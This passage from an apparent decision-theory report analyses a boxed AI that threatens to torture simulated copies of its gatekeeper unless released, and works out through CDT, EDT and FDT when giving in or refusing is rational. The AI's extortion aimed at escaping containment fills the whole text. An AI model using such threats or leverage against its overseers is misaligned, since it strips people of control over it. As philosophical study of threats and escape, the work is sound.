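The published form of this argument concerns Newcomb's problem. The statistician Radford Neal set it out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), crediting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a blogger known as Count Iblis with reaching the same idea independently in 2005. Because a person's choice might depend on any detail of their memories, the only plausible method Neal can find for predicting it nearly always correctly is to measure the person's brain and simulate it. If such a simulation is conscious, the person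 choosing cannot rule out being the simulation. If they are the simulation, the predictor has not yet filled the opaque box, and taking only that box causes the predictor to put the million in it. The philosopher David Lewis had described prediction by replica in 1979 but did not draw this conclusion.

Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a credence of one half in being the simulation, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both. A causal agent therefore takes one box without supposing that he can change the past. Any credence above 1 in 1,001 is enough. With stakes like these, the choice between SIA and SSA matters little. In their model of a predictor who is right 75% of the time, the agent is one-third likely to be a simulation under SIA and one-quarter likely under SSA, and he should take one box in either case.

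A commenter on the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, which makes a similar argument, objected that an agent who allows his choice to affect an earlier prediction has abandoned causal decision theory. Neal replied that there is no backward causation, because the simulated person chooses before the predictor acts. He compared the agent's uncertainty to that of someone who knows he is descended from a famous person but not whether he is a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

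Applied to the boxed AI's threat, the argument can make refusal self-supporting. Suppose the AI runs one trial simulation of the gatekeeper. If the trial run refuses, the AI threatens nobody else and tortures nobody. If it gives in, the AI starts N copies and threatens them along with the original. An impartial gatekeeper who expects to refuse can infer that he is the trial run, since otherwise he wouldn't be hearing the threat. If he gave in, the AI would then threaten people who would refuse, as he had expected to, and it would torture all N copies, so he has good reason to keep refusing.

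But an impartial gatekeeper who expects to release the AI can also be content with his choice. He may then be the trial run, the original or one of the N copies. Refusing would prevent L if he were the trial run or the original, and would cause T if he were a copy. He should therefore refuse only if 2L is greater than NT. In the running example, 2L is 2,000 and NT is 1,000,000, so he should release the AI. Both policies are therefore ratifiable, and CDT does not by itself move him from always releasing, which leads to a loss of 1,000, to always refusing, which leads to no harm.

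Cooper and colleagues find the same difficulty in a game between twins, where one twin deciding how often to cooperate can settle on never, about 36% of the time, or about 88%. The last is the best policy available to her and 36% is the worst. Their theorem guarantees that the best policy is among those she can settle on, but not that a causal agent will settle on it.

All of this assumes that the gatekeeper in the trial run cares about what happens outside it. Neal's 2006 argument assumes that the simulated person has sympathy for the real one, or was going to give the money to charity anyway. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes a similar assumption and concedes that the argument may fail without it. A self-interested gatekeeper in the trial run who expects the AI simply to switch him off gains nothing by refusing. Unless the gatekeeper is certain that he will refuse, he also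 has some chance of being one of the later copies, and his choice again depends on the comparison between NT and L.

What causal reasoning recommends also depends on what the AI does to its trial runs. In Wei Dai's variant, the AI tortures the simulations that refuse, so a self-interested trial run has the same reason to give in as any other copy. In the running example, an impartial trial run would accept the torture of one person to prevent a loss of 1,000.

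The AI may also predict the gatekeeper's choice without running a simulation that he could be. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, distinguishes simulation from prediction by ordinary statistics. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time by using something like church membership or library records. Nobody in the town could be a simulation, and Neal argues that they should all take both boxes. A boxed AI that judged its gatekeeper from his file, or from how other gatekeepers had behaved, would likewise give him no causal reason to refuse. Neal would say the same of an AI whose simulations were not conscious, since a conscious gatekeeper would know he was not one of them. But Armstrong's AI can make perfect conscious copies, so it would have little need for cruder methods.

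Neal finds that choosing at random may be best when the predictor runs several imperfect simulations. He also finds that a causal agent's decisions can become unstable in "Newcomb insurance", a variant with several choices in sequence, although he thinks there are reasonable ways to settle them. The guarantee from Cooper and colleagues holds only if the predictor's response changes smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act. It would not cover an AI that could read the gatekeeper's probability of giving in directly from his brain and made its threat only when that probability passed some cut-off.

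## What evidential reasoning recommends

An evidential gatekeeper asks what he would learn by giving each answer. If his copies are perfect, he learns from his own answer what every copy and the real gatekeeper outside the simulation answer. As before, q is 1. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

### One answer, given a million times

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) show in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* how this kind of evidence changes a decision, using a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. A causal agent treats the probability p that the other cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects. An evidential agent reasons that the two must act alike, which makes cooperating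 worth 2 and defecting worth 1, so it cooperates.

MacDermott and colleagues trace the correlation to a common cause, the source code that both agents run. An agent can find out what the code will do only by deciding, and it then also knows what its twin does. The correlation doesn't require the agents to care about each other. In the forum post *can you control the past*, the agent is an AI system that wants money only for itself, and it receives the same inputs as its copy.

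The gatekeeper and his perfect copies can each be certain that all the others will make the same choice, whether that is to refuse or to release the AI. So even a copy, whose button is simulated, learns from his own choice whether the original has let the AI out.

### Why the two theories usually agree

Suppose the gatekeeper is impartial and the copies are already running. If he releases the AI, the original also releases it and no copy refuses, so the loss is L for certain. If he refuses, everyone refuses, and the loss is NT for certain. He should therefore release the AI when NT > L, which is the same threshold that causal reasoning gives. The running example meets this condition, so he should release the AI there.

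EDT and CDT disagree in the twins' game but agree here. The causal gatekeeper's expected losses were NT/(N + 1) for refusing and L/(N + 1) for releasing. He considers the effect of a single answer and averages it over the N + 1 people he might be. The evidential gatekeeper adds up the effects of all N + 1 answers, because he can infer the others from his own. His totals, NT and L, are N + 1 times the causal averages, so both theories rank the two options the same way.

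Evidential and causal reasoning agree here because each answer does separate harm and the gatekeeper cares about every harm equally. They would also agree about the Prisoner's Dilemma if each twin cared equally about both payoffs. Cooperating would then raise the total payoff by 1 whatever the other twin did, so a causal agent would cooperate too. They disagree about the usual version because each twin wants the other's cooperation for selfish reasons, and its own choice is evidence of that cooperation but doesn't cause it.

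Both theories also give the same verdict for a self-interested gatekeeper whose copies already exist. There are N + 1 people whatever he answers, so his answer is no evidence about which one he is. It is evidence about what the others answer, but he doesn't care about that.

For an impartial gatekeeper, the agreement between CDT and EDT depends on his considering himself equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies. If he thinks he is w times as likely to be the original as to be any particular copy, CDT recommends releasing the AI when NT > wL. EDT's verdict doesn't depend on w, because the total loss is NT if he refuses and L if he releases, whoever he is. If w is 2,000 in the running example, CDT recommends refusing and EDT recommends releasing. An impartial evidential gatekeeper is therefore unaffected by the objections to the equal split that could leave a causal gatekeeper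 without a verdict.

The gatekeeper should release the AI even if he is certain that he is outside the simulation, provided that every copy is just as certain. If he had proof and the copies did not, they would be reasoning from different evidence, and he could infer much less about their answers from his own.

### When releasing the AI proves that he is outside

Under the later-copies reading, the gatekeeper can also infer from his answer who he is. He is the original if he releases the AI and almost certainly a copy if he refuses.

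An impartial gatekeeper still compares NT with L. A self-interested one now compares different quantities:

expected loss from refusing = T × N/(N + 1)

expected loss from releasing = L

In the running example, these are 0.999999 and 1,000, so he refuses. When the copies already existed, he released the AI because he had only about a one-in-a-million chance of being the person who would suffer L. Now, if he releases it, he is certain to be that person.

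The number of copies hardly matters any more. He releases the AI if L is below a threshold, which rises from half of T with one copy to just under T with a million. No number of copies can raise it above T, so the AI can't persuade him by claiming more copies if its release would be worse for him than the torture. If the AI would only kill him, L is 0.04 T on the earlier one-to-one figure, and he releases it.

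EDT avoids CDT's instability in this case because it evaluates each answer on the assumption that the gatekeeper gives it. It also doesn't require a choice between SIA and SSA. Once he assumes that he refuses, only one possible world remains, with N + 1 people in it, and SIA and SSA agree about that world.

### Torture whatever the copies answer

A commenter in the 2010 thread proposed a "nastier" version, designed to rely on evidential reasoning alone. If the gatekeeper refuses, the AI will create several million simulated beings, put each through a similar conversation, and torture them all whatever they answer, so a simulated being can no longer protect anyone by giving in.

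Suppose the gatekeeper is self-interested, his copies are perfect, the loss from release (L) is 0.1 and the loss from torture (T) is 1. CDT recommends refusing. If he is a copy, the AI will torture him whatever he chooses, and if he is the original, he loses 0.1 by releasing the AI and nothing by refusing. EDT recommends releasing it. If he releases it, he must be the original, and he loses 0.1. If he refuses, he is almost certainly a copy who will be tortured, and his expected loss is 0.999999.

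The table compares this version with the earlier ones for a self-interested gatekeeper, with T = 1 and a million copies.

| Version of the threat | L | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing copies, tortured if they refuse | 1,000 | Release | Release |
| Existing copies, tortured if they refuse | 0.1 | Release | Release |
| Later copies, tortured if they refuse | 1,000 | Unstable: settles on refusing with probability 0.001 (SIA) or 0.999 (SSA) | Refuse |
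| Later copies, tortured if they refuse | 0.1 | Unstable: settles on refusing with probability 0.0000001 (SIA) or 0.09 (SSA) | Release |
| Later copies, tortured whatever they answer | 1,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Later copies, tortured whatever they answer | 0.1 | Refuse | Release |

For later copies, EDT gives the same verdict whether or not the torture depends on their answers. If the copies are perfect, none of them releases the AI, so it makes no difference what would happen to one that did.

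The theories agree on the commenter's version if the gatekeeper is impartial. If he is a copy, his answer changes nothing, and if he is the original, refusing causes N people to be tortured. Under CDT, he should therefore also compare NT with L.

### Whether this is managing the news

The philosopher David Lewis objected that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The self-interested gatekeeper in the commenter's version seems to do this, because he gives up 0.1 to learn that he is outside the box, although giving it up does not put him there.

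The commenter extended the same reasoning. Suppose someone builds a machine that, when switched on, will simulate a huge number of people in his present situation and then give each of them an afterlife of ten thousand years. If he switches it on, he should conclude that he is almost certainly one of the simulated people and expect the afterlife. The commenter, who was sympathetic to EDT, admitted that this may seem strange.

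Soares and Fallenstein make the objection with a case they call Evidential Blackmail, also known as XOR Blackmail. An artificial agent that trades on the stock market believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly from its source code. The researcher sends the agent a message if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay $100 million on receiving the message. The message explains this rule and asks for the money.

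An evidential agent that receives the message pays. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A causal agent refuses, because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

An agent that always pays loses far more on average than one that always refuses, though both face the same 0.4% risk of scandal. The agent that always pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. The agent that always refuses gets the message only when there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

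Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with a defence of EDT: an agent who knows itself well enough will usually have no reason to choose an act merely because it would be good news. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calls this the "tickle" defence. On this view, sophisticated agents can break the correlation between their acts and the state of the world by examining their own beliefs and desires. Huttegger argues that the defence works for some kinds of deliberation, and that EDT and CDT agree in those cases.

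Soares and Fallenstein say Eells's defence does not apply to Evidential Blackmail. The correlation comes from the researcher's rule for sending the message, so the agent can't remove it by knowing its own desires better. The boxed AI follows a similar rule, since it makes copies only if the original gatekeeper refuses. Self-knowledge is therefore unlikely to help the gatekeeper either.

Defenders of EDT can reply that the agent has already received the message when it chooses. Among agents in that position, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million. The $0.6 million average includes the occasions on which a refusing agent receives no message, and this agent knows that this isn't one of them. An evidential agent that considered the matter beforehand would commit to refusing. Defenders can reply similarly about the gatekeeper. If he follows CDT, he worries that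 he may be a copy who releases the AI and is tortured anyway, but if the copies are perfect, no such copy exists. Everyone who releases the AI escapes torture, and almost everyone who refuses is tortured.

This is a version of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for EDT, which appeals to evidential agents' success in Newcomb's problem. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) answers that for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better on average than the other, and he describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. In the commenter's version, the people who refuse and suffer are copies who had no opportunity to escape. The original has that opportunity whichever answer he gives,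 and he does better by refusing.

Wells's distinction seems decisive against the self-interested gatekeeper, whose only reason for releasing the AI is what doing so would tell him about himself. The impartial gatekeeper has a causal reason to release it, because if he is the original, doing so prevents the torture of a million people, whereas paying the researcher prevents nothing.

### What the threat tells him about the AI's prediction

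An AI that can copy the gatekeeper can probably predict him, and it has more reason to threaten people who will give in. Suppose it threatens 90% of the gatekeepers who would release it and 10% of those who would refuse. If a gatekeeper initially thinks he is equally likely to release it or refuse, hearing the threat should lower his credence that he will refuse from 50% to 10%.

He learns something about himself from this, but it gives him no reason to release the AI. EDT compares the expected outcomes of refusing and releasing, given that he has heard the threat. Refusing can't be evidence that the AI didn't threaten him, because he knows it did. He is like the evidential agent in front of two transparent boxes, who can already see what the predictor did. At most, his refusal would be evidence that the AI had misjudged him, and since q is 1, it would carry out the threat anyway.

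If the AI never errs and threatens only people who will give in, the probability of refusing after hearing the threat is zero. EDT then cannot evaluate refusal, because probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined. Soares and Fallenstein raise this as a general problem for EDT and argue that adding a little uncertainty does not solve it. They describe an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays strike it, so taking that action would be evidence that it had been damaged. Likewise, a gatekeeper who was almost certain to give in but refuses might have to conclude that he is a faulty copy.

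The AI can also use the threat to make its prediction. In the trial-run case from the previous section, the AI threatens the original and N copies only if one earlier simulation gives in. If an impartial gatekeeper refuses, he must be that simulation, and no harm follows. If he releases the AI, so do all the others, and the loss is L. EDT therefore recommends refusing for any N, whereas a causal gatekeeper could also settle on releasing the AI.

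### Copies that are only similar

Soares and Fallenstein point out that cooperation can make sense even if the twin is not identical. If the other player makes the same choice 90% of the time, cooperating in their game is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

How reliable the correlation has to be depends on the stakes. In their game, cooperation is better only if the players match more than 75% of the time. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* notes that in Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time is enough to justify taking one box. Paying in Evidential Blackmail requires a far better predictor because scandals are so rare. If the researcher is right 99% of the time, a message sent to an agent that refuses more likely results from a wrong prediction than from a scandal. The chance of a scandal is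 only about 28%, so refusing has an expected cost of about $43 million. An evidential agent pays only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time.

For an impartial gatekeeper with existing copies, similarity makes no difference to the verdict. Let d be the amount by which his own refusal raises the probability that any other given person in his situation refuses. Perfect copies give d = 1, and people whose choices are unrelated give d = 0. If he considers himself equally likely to be any of the N + 1 people, then

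expected loss from refusing − expected loss from releasing = (NT − L) × (1 + Nd)/(N + 1)

The second factor is positive for any d from 0 to 1, so the threshold is always NT > L. When d is 0, the comparison is the causal one. If people match the gatekeeper's answer 90% of the time, whichever answer he gives, d is 0.8 and the difference between the options is about 80% as large as with perfect copies.

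Similarity matters much more to a self-interested gatekeeper under the later-copies reading, because releasing the AI no longer proves that he is the original. Suppose he initially thinks the original is equally likely to refuse or to release the AI, and that if the original refuses, 10% of the million copies release it. In Armstrong's version, the AI spares the copies that release it.

Under SSA, he is about 91% likely to be the original if he releases the AI. Releasing it therefore carries an expected loss of about 909 in the running example, so he still refuses. Under SIA, the 100,000 possible copies who release the AI far outweigh the one possible original who does, so he is almost certainly a copy even if he releases it. His expected loss from releasing it is then only about 0.01, and he releases it. EDT recommends refusal under SIA only if fewer than about one copy in a thousand would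 answer differently from the original.

The commenter who proposed torture regardless of the answer thought that the copies need not resemble the gatekeeper and might even belong to another species. Refusing would still prove that the original gatekeeper had refused, because simulated beings exist only if he refused. Releasing the AI would leave open the possibility that the original had released it and that no simulated beings existed.

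Whether that is enough depends on how he weighs worlds with different numbers of people, a question the commenter deliberately set aside. Suppose L is 0.1 and half the simulated beings release the AI, so that their answers give no evidence about the original's. Under SSA, the gatekeeper's expected loss is about 0.4 if he releases the AI and about 1 if he refuses, so the threat works on him even though his answer isn't correlated with theirs. Under SIA, he is almost certain to be a simulated being whichever answer he gives, and refusing is very slightly better.

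## What updateless reasoning recommends

CDT and EDT evaluate the gatekeeper's options after he has read the threat. An updateless gatekeeper follows the policy that would have looked best before he read anything, given that the AI may choose whom to threaten by predicting how each person would answer. If it threatens only people who will give in, someone with a firm policy of refusing never receives the threat.

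### Comparing the two policies

Let a be the probability that the AI makes the threat if the gatekeeper's policy is to refuse, and b the probability that it does so if his policy is to release the AI. The gatekeeper is impartial, and his copies are perfect, so they follow the same policy he does.

A policy of refusing does harm only if the AI makes a genuine threat, in which case it tortures all N copies. A policy of releasing does harm L whenever the AI makes the threat, even if it is bluffing.

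expected loss from a policy of refusing = a × q × N × T

expected loss from a policy of releasing = b × L

He should therefore refuse when

a/b < L/(qNT)

The ratio a/b measures how much the AI's threats depend on the gatekeeper's policy. It is 1 if the AI threatens everyone alike and 0 if it never threatens people who would refuse.

In the running example with q at 1, the right-hand side is 1,000/1,000,000, so the gatekeeper should refuse only if the AI is less than a thousandth as likely to threaten a refuser as someone who would give in. Suppose it threatens everyone who would give in and one refuser in 10,000. A policy of refusing then has an expected loss of 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100, against 1,000 for releasing the AI, so he refuses. If the AI instead threatens one refuser in a hundred, the expected loss from refusing is 10,000, so he releases it.

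That is a demanding standard. The AI in the previous section threatened 90% of the gatekeepers who would release it and only 10% of those who would refuse, but an updateless gatekeeper would still release it, because refusing has an expected loss of 100,000 and releasing has an expected loss of 900.

If a and b are equal, they cancel out. With q at 1, the gatekeeper should release the AI when NT > L, the same threshold that CDT and EDT gave for existing copies. Updateless reasoning therefore contains no general rule against giving in to threats. When it recommends refusing and the other two theories recommend releasing, the difference comes entirely from the AI's tendency to spare people who would refuse.

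The more copies the AI threatens to torture, the stronger that habit has to be. The table gives the highest value of a/b at which he should refuse. The last column uses the earlier figure for an AI that would kill everyone, and counts a year of torture as a hundred lost years of life.

| Number of copies | Limit on a/b if L = 1,000 | Limit on a/b if L = 3.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3,200 |
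| 1 million | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 4 million | 0.00025 | 0.8 |
| 1 trillion | 0.000000001 | 0.0000032 |

If the limit is above 1, he should refuse even if the AI ignores his policy. If it is below 1, the AI can lower it further by threatening more copies, as long as the larger threat is equally credible. This fails only for an AI that never threatens refusers, because a is then zero and refusing carries no penalty for any N. One example is the AI that tests its threat on a single trial simulation and goes no further if that simulation refuses.

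The gatekeeper does not need to work out who he is. He uses the value q had before he counted the people in his situation, so he does not need to choose between SIA and SSA, and the objections to dividing credence equally do not apply to his reasoning. However, he has to estimate a and b, which depend on how the AI selects its victims, and he may have very little evidence about that.

For a self-interested gatekeeper, the answer depends on whose interests the policy is meant to serve. If he chooses the policy before any copies exist, he knows that he is the original and that only the AI's release can hurt him. He loses nothing by refusing and bL by releasing the AI, so he refuses no matter how many copies it threatens or how it picks its targets. But a selfish copy has no obvious reason to honour this policy, because doing so means accepting a thousand years of torture to protect a man he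 cares nothing about.

### Blackmailers who predict

Soares and Fallenstein use a problem they call Counterfactual Blackmail to argue for choosing policies. The stock-trading agent from Evidential Blackmail again faces a researcher who can predict it perfectly. This time the researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will deploy the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

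A causal agent that finds the virus already deployed pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. Paying does stop the crash here, whereas in Evidential Blackmail it did nothing to prevent the scandal. An agent that chooses a policy compares "always pay" with "never pay". The researcher would deploy the virus against an agent that always pays but not against one that never pays, so the agent adopts "never pay" and keeps to it even if it sees the virus. If the researcher is fallible, refusing is the better policy by the formula above when a/b is below 100/150, which includes the case where the researcher attacks refusers half as often as payers.

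The "mechanical blackmail" problem in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) has stakes closer to the gatekeeper's. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts her victims perfectly and runs the program only if she foresees payment. Causal and evidential agents both pay, since they can see that the program is running. Both would also have paid for a chance to bind themselves beforehand to refuse.

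Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT). Its agents, like Dai's, choose the output of a mathematical function on behalf of every system that computes it. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is in effect one of those systems, so when the agent imagines choosing differently, it must also imagine that the predictor foresaw the different choice. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation between choice and prediction "subjunctive dependence" and say it involves no signal travelling back in time.

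An agent that follows functional decision theory compares two hypothetical worlds when it receives the blackmail letter. If its decision function outputs "pay" on receiving such a letter, the blackmailer sends one and the agent loses $1,000. If the function outputs "refuse", the blackmailer almost certainly never sends it. The second world is better, so the agent refuses. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy*) presented the theory as an answer to counterexamples facing both CDT and EDT.

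The functional agent refuses only when refusing loses less on average than paying. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, less than the $1,000 that payers lose. The two losses are equal at an error rate of 0.1%. (They write that the agent pays at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110, so this is probably a slip for 0.11%.) The running example has the same break-even rate, one in a thousand, because in both cases the threatened harm is a thousand times the loss from giving in.

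### Whether the AI would spare a refuser

Both of these blackmailers have a strong reason to leave refusers alone. The researcher would lose $150 million in the crash, and the other blackmailer would incriminate herself. By contrast, Armstrong's AI would lose almost nothing by sending Dave one more message.

Suppose the AI loses c by making the threat and gains G if it is freed. It then benefits on average from threatening anyone whose probability of giving in is above c/G. If c is a thousandth of G, it threatens even a gatekeeper whom it considers 99% likely to refuse. His policy protects him only if the AI is more than 99.9% sure that he will stick to it. As c approaches zero, the AI threatens almost everyone, a/b approaches 1, and the updateless gatekeeper must again compare NT with L.

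Accurate prediction is therefore not enough, because the AI must also have some reason to act on its predictions. Suppose it threatens everyone who would give in, but in two cases out of a thousand it threatens people without consulting its prediction. Then a is at least 0.002, which is enough in the running example that the gatekeeper should release it.

### Being updateless is a separate choice

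MacDermott and colleagues separate two features of FDT. First, it is updateless, whereas ordinary CDT and EDT are "updateful". Second, it works out the consequences of a choice through a hypothetical intervention on that choice, as CDT does, but the intervention also changes every other instance of the agent's source code. Evidential, causal and functional reasoning can each be updateful or updateless, which gives six decision theories.

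The table shows how MacDermott and colleagues classify them on two problems from earlier sections, and adds the boxed AI. The last column assumes an impartial gatekeeper with existing copies, and an AI that threatens everyone who would give in and one in 10,000 of those who would refuse. It also assumes that the AI predicts and copies the gatekeeper only after he has settled his policy.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem with the million in view | Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin | The boxed AI's threat |
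|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take both boxes | Cooperate | Release |
| CDT | Take both boxes | Defect | Release |
| Updateful FDT | Take both boxes | Cooperate | Release |
| Updateless EDT | Take one box | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless CDT | Take one box | Defect | Refuse |
| FDT | Take one box | Cooperate | Refuse |

The theories split over the AI in the same way as over the transparent boxes. The three updateless theories recommend refusing and the three updateful ones recommend releasing, although the theories within each group differ on the twin case. A gatekeeper can therefore accept the argument for refusing without taking a side between CDT and EDT.

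The assumption about timing matters for updateless CDT. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail, the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from its original source code, and the agent later gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will always refuse. An updateless causal agent declines, because nothing it does now can change a prediction based on its original code. It expects to be blackmailed anyway and would rather be able to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

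The boxed AI could put its gatekeeper in this position by predicting his response from a brain scan made before he had formed any policy. Under Armstrong's first message, in which the AI tortures the copies if the original refuses, an updateless causal gatekeeper would then treat the threat as equally likely whatever he decided, so he would give in whenever NT > L. A functional gatekeeper would still refuse if the AI rarely threatened refusers, because the scanned brain and his present one would compute the same function.

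Several objections to FDT apply only to its functional half. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that imagining a different output from a mathematical function means supposing something mathematically false, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If the function in fact outputs "refuse", the supposition that it outputs "pay" implies both that the blackmailer sends the letter and that she doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT leaves this problem open.

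In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever an ordinary one prints none, and none where an ordinary one prints a minus sign. The two calculators compute the same thing in different notation if the foreign minus sign means "positive", but different things if it means "negative", and the machinery alone does not determine which description is right.

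He also argues that FDT gives the wrong answer for most predictors, because they would rely on statistics, as in Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians, rather than run anyone's algorithm. Under FDT, the match between prediction and choice would count as a mere correlation, so the theory would recommend taking both boxes. Likewise, if the boxed AI selected its targets by nationality, a gatekeeper following FDT would conclude that his policy made no difference and treat a and b as equal.

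An updateless evidential gatekeeper avoids the first two objections, because he needs to know only how often the AI threatens people who follow each policy. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. As far as they can tell, the two recommend different choices only in problems whose definitions philosophers consider questionable. But the objection critics press hardest is to updatelessness itself, so it applies to updateless EDT too.

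### Once the threat has been made

Suppose the gatekeeper in the running example has adopted a policy of refusing because the AI threatens only one refuser in 10,000, but the AI then threatens him. If he refuses now, the AI will torture a million people, while releasing it would do a thousandth as much harm. His reputation for refusing has already failed to prevent the threat, and refusing now cannot change that.

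Schwarz makes the point with a smaller demand: a man can pay a blackmailer one dollar to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin him. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse, but Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He adds two conditions to rule out easy replies. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so she can sometimes threaten a person who will refuse. The victim is also certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so he can't be refusing to deter anyone else.

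One defender of FDT commented that the theory does recommend paying if the demand is small enough compared with the threatened harm and the blackmailer often enough threatens people regardless of whether they would pay. This is right, and the formula gives the threshold. If ruin costs $100,000 and the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, an FDT agent pays the dollar unless the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in 100,000 of those who would refuse. Schwarz replied that the example needs only a blackmailer who is more reliable than that at sparing refusers, and that such a blackmailer is always possible.

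MacAskill turns the objection into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. MacAskill argues that any theory that violates it is implausible.

His example is called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn him to death if he takes it, while the right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated him and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that he would take the right one. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying she expected him to take the right box. FDT recommends the left box, even though the man can see the bomb and knows it will kill him. People who would take the left box nearly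 always find it empty and save $100, so taking it is the better policy unless death is more than about 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar.

An updateless gatekeeper who hears the threat faces the same kind of choice, but a much less reliable predictor is enough to create it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that refusing to pay after receiving the letter is odd, but argue that agents who refuse do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success.

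On the figures above, the AI would threaten all of 10,000 gatekeepers who would give in, for a total loss of 10 million, but only one of 10,000 who would refuse, for a loss of one million. As a group, the refusers lose a tenth as much. But among gatekeepers who have actually received the threat, refusing leads to a thousand times as much harm as giving in. Schwarz thinks that a decision theory should do well in the problems people actually face, however those problems arose, but he admits that he cannot prove this is the right test.

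Testing the theories on whole populations does not settle the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. The problem is fair in this sense if the boxed AI threatens people because of the answer they would give, but not if it singles out followers of a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness, and Schwarz sees no independent definition on which FDT always wins.

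He offers the case of a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended childlessness, the son might never have existed, and he would rather live miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, while someone who follows CDT remains childless and happy. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, the FDT defender Heighn objects that the comparison is unfair because the father follows FDT whichever theory the son follows. If father and son always share a theory, the followers of CDT are never born. That makes the comparison fair but changes the problem, and it doesn't explain why a man who already exists should act as though his existence were still in doubt.

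A better argument for refusing is that an AI that can predict the gatekeeper's policy can also predict any exceptions to it. If he intends to refuse but would give in once threatened, his policy is to give in. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a functional agent holding the blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT, even temporarily, because it thinks agents disposed to switch receive more letters. So nobody can have this protection without being disposed to make things worse for themselves if a threat comes anyway. Schwarz can accept all of this and still hold that acting on that disposition is irrational, since he says himself that people are sometimes better off being irrational.

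Another defence, which a reader put to Schwarz, is that the person reading the threat may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, and probably does if he refuses. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The gatekeeper can't be so sure, because the AI may predict him by running a conscious simulation. But this is the causal argument about trial runs again, which doesn't depend on updatelessness.

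The same applies to Bomb if the predictor's simulation was conscious and saw the same bomb and note. A man who expects to take the left box can infer that he is almost certainly the simulation, since the real man would see a bomb only if the predictor had failed. By taking the left box, he saves the real man $100. But a man who expects to take the right box has about an even chance of being real, so he would be foolish to change his mind. Causal reasoning can therefore support either choice, as it did for the boxed AI's trial run.

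Schwarz suggests changing what people want to get the benefits of refusing. A proud man who would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer will refuse even if he follows CDT, and blackmailers will leave him alone. If the copies already exist, the gatekeeper would need remarkable pride to refuse. In the running example, a causal gatekeeper refuses only if he considers his own giving in at least 0.999 times as bad as a thousand years of torture.

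The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to end the stalemate by treating updatelessness as a kind of promise. Everyone agrees that a person who expects a predictor to blackmail him should bind himself to refuse if he can. The post proposes that people commit in advance to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who does this behaves as FDT recommends, but needn't claim that refusing is rational at the moment of choice. On this view, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" studies how people should force their future selves to be irrational. The post offers this framing for readers who find FDT's recommendations absurd, but favors a different one.

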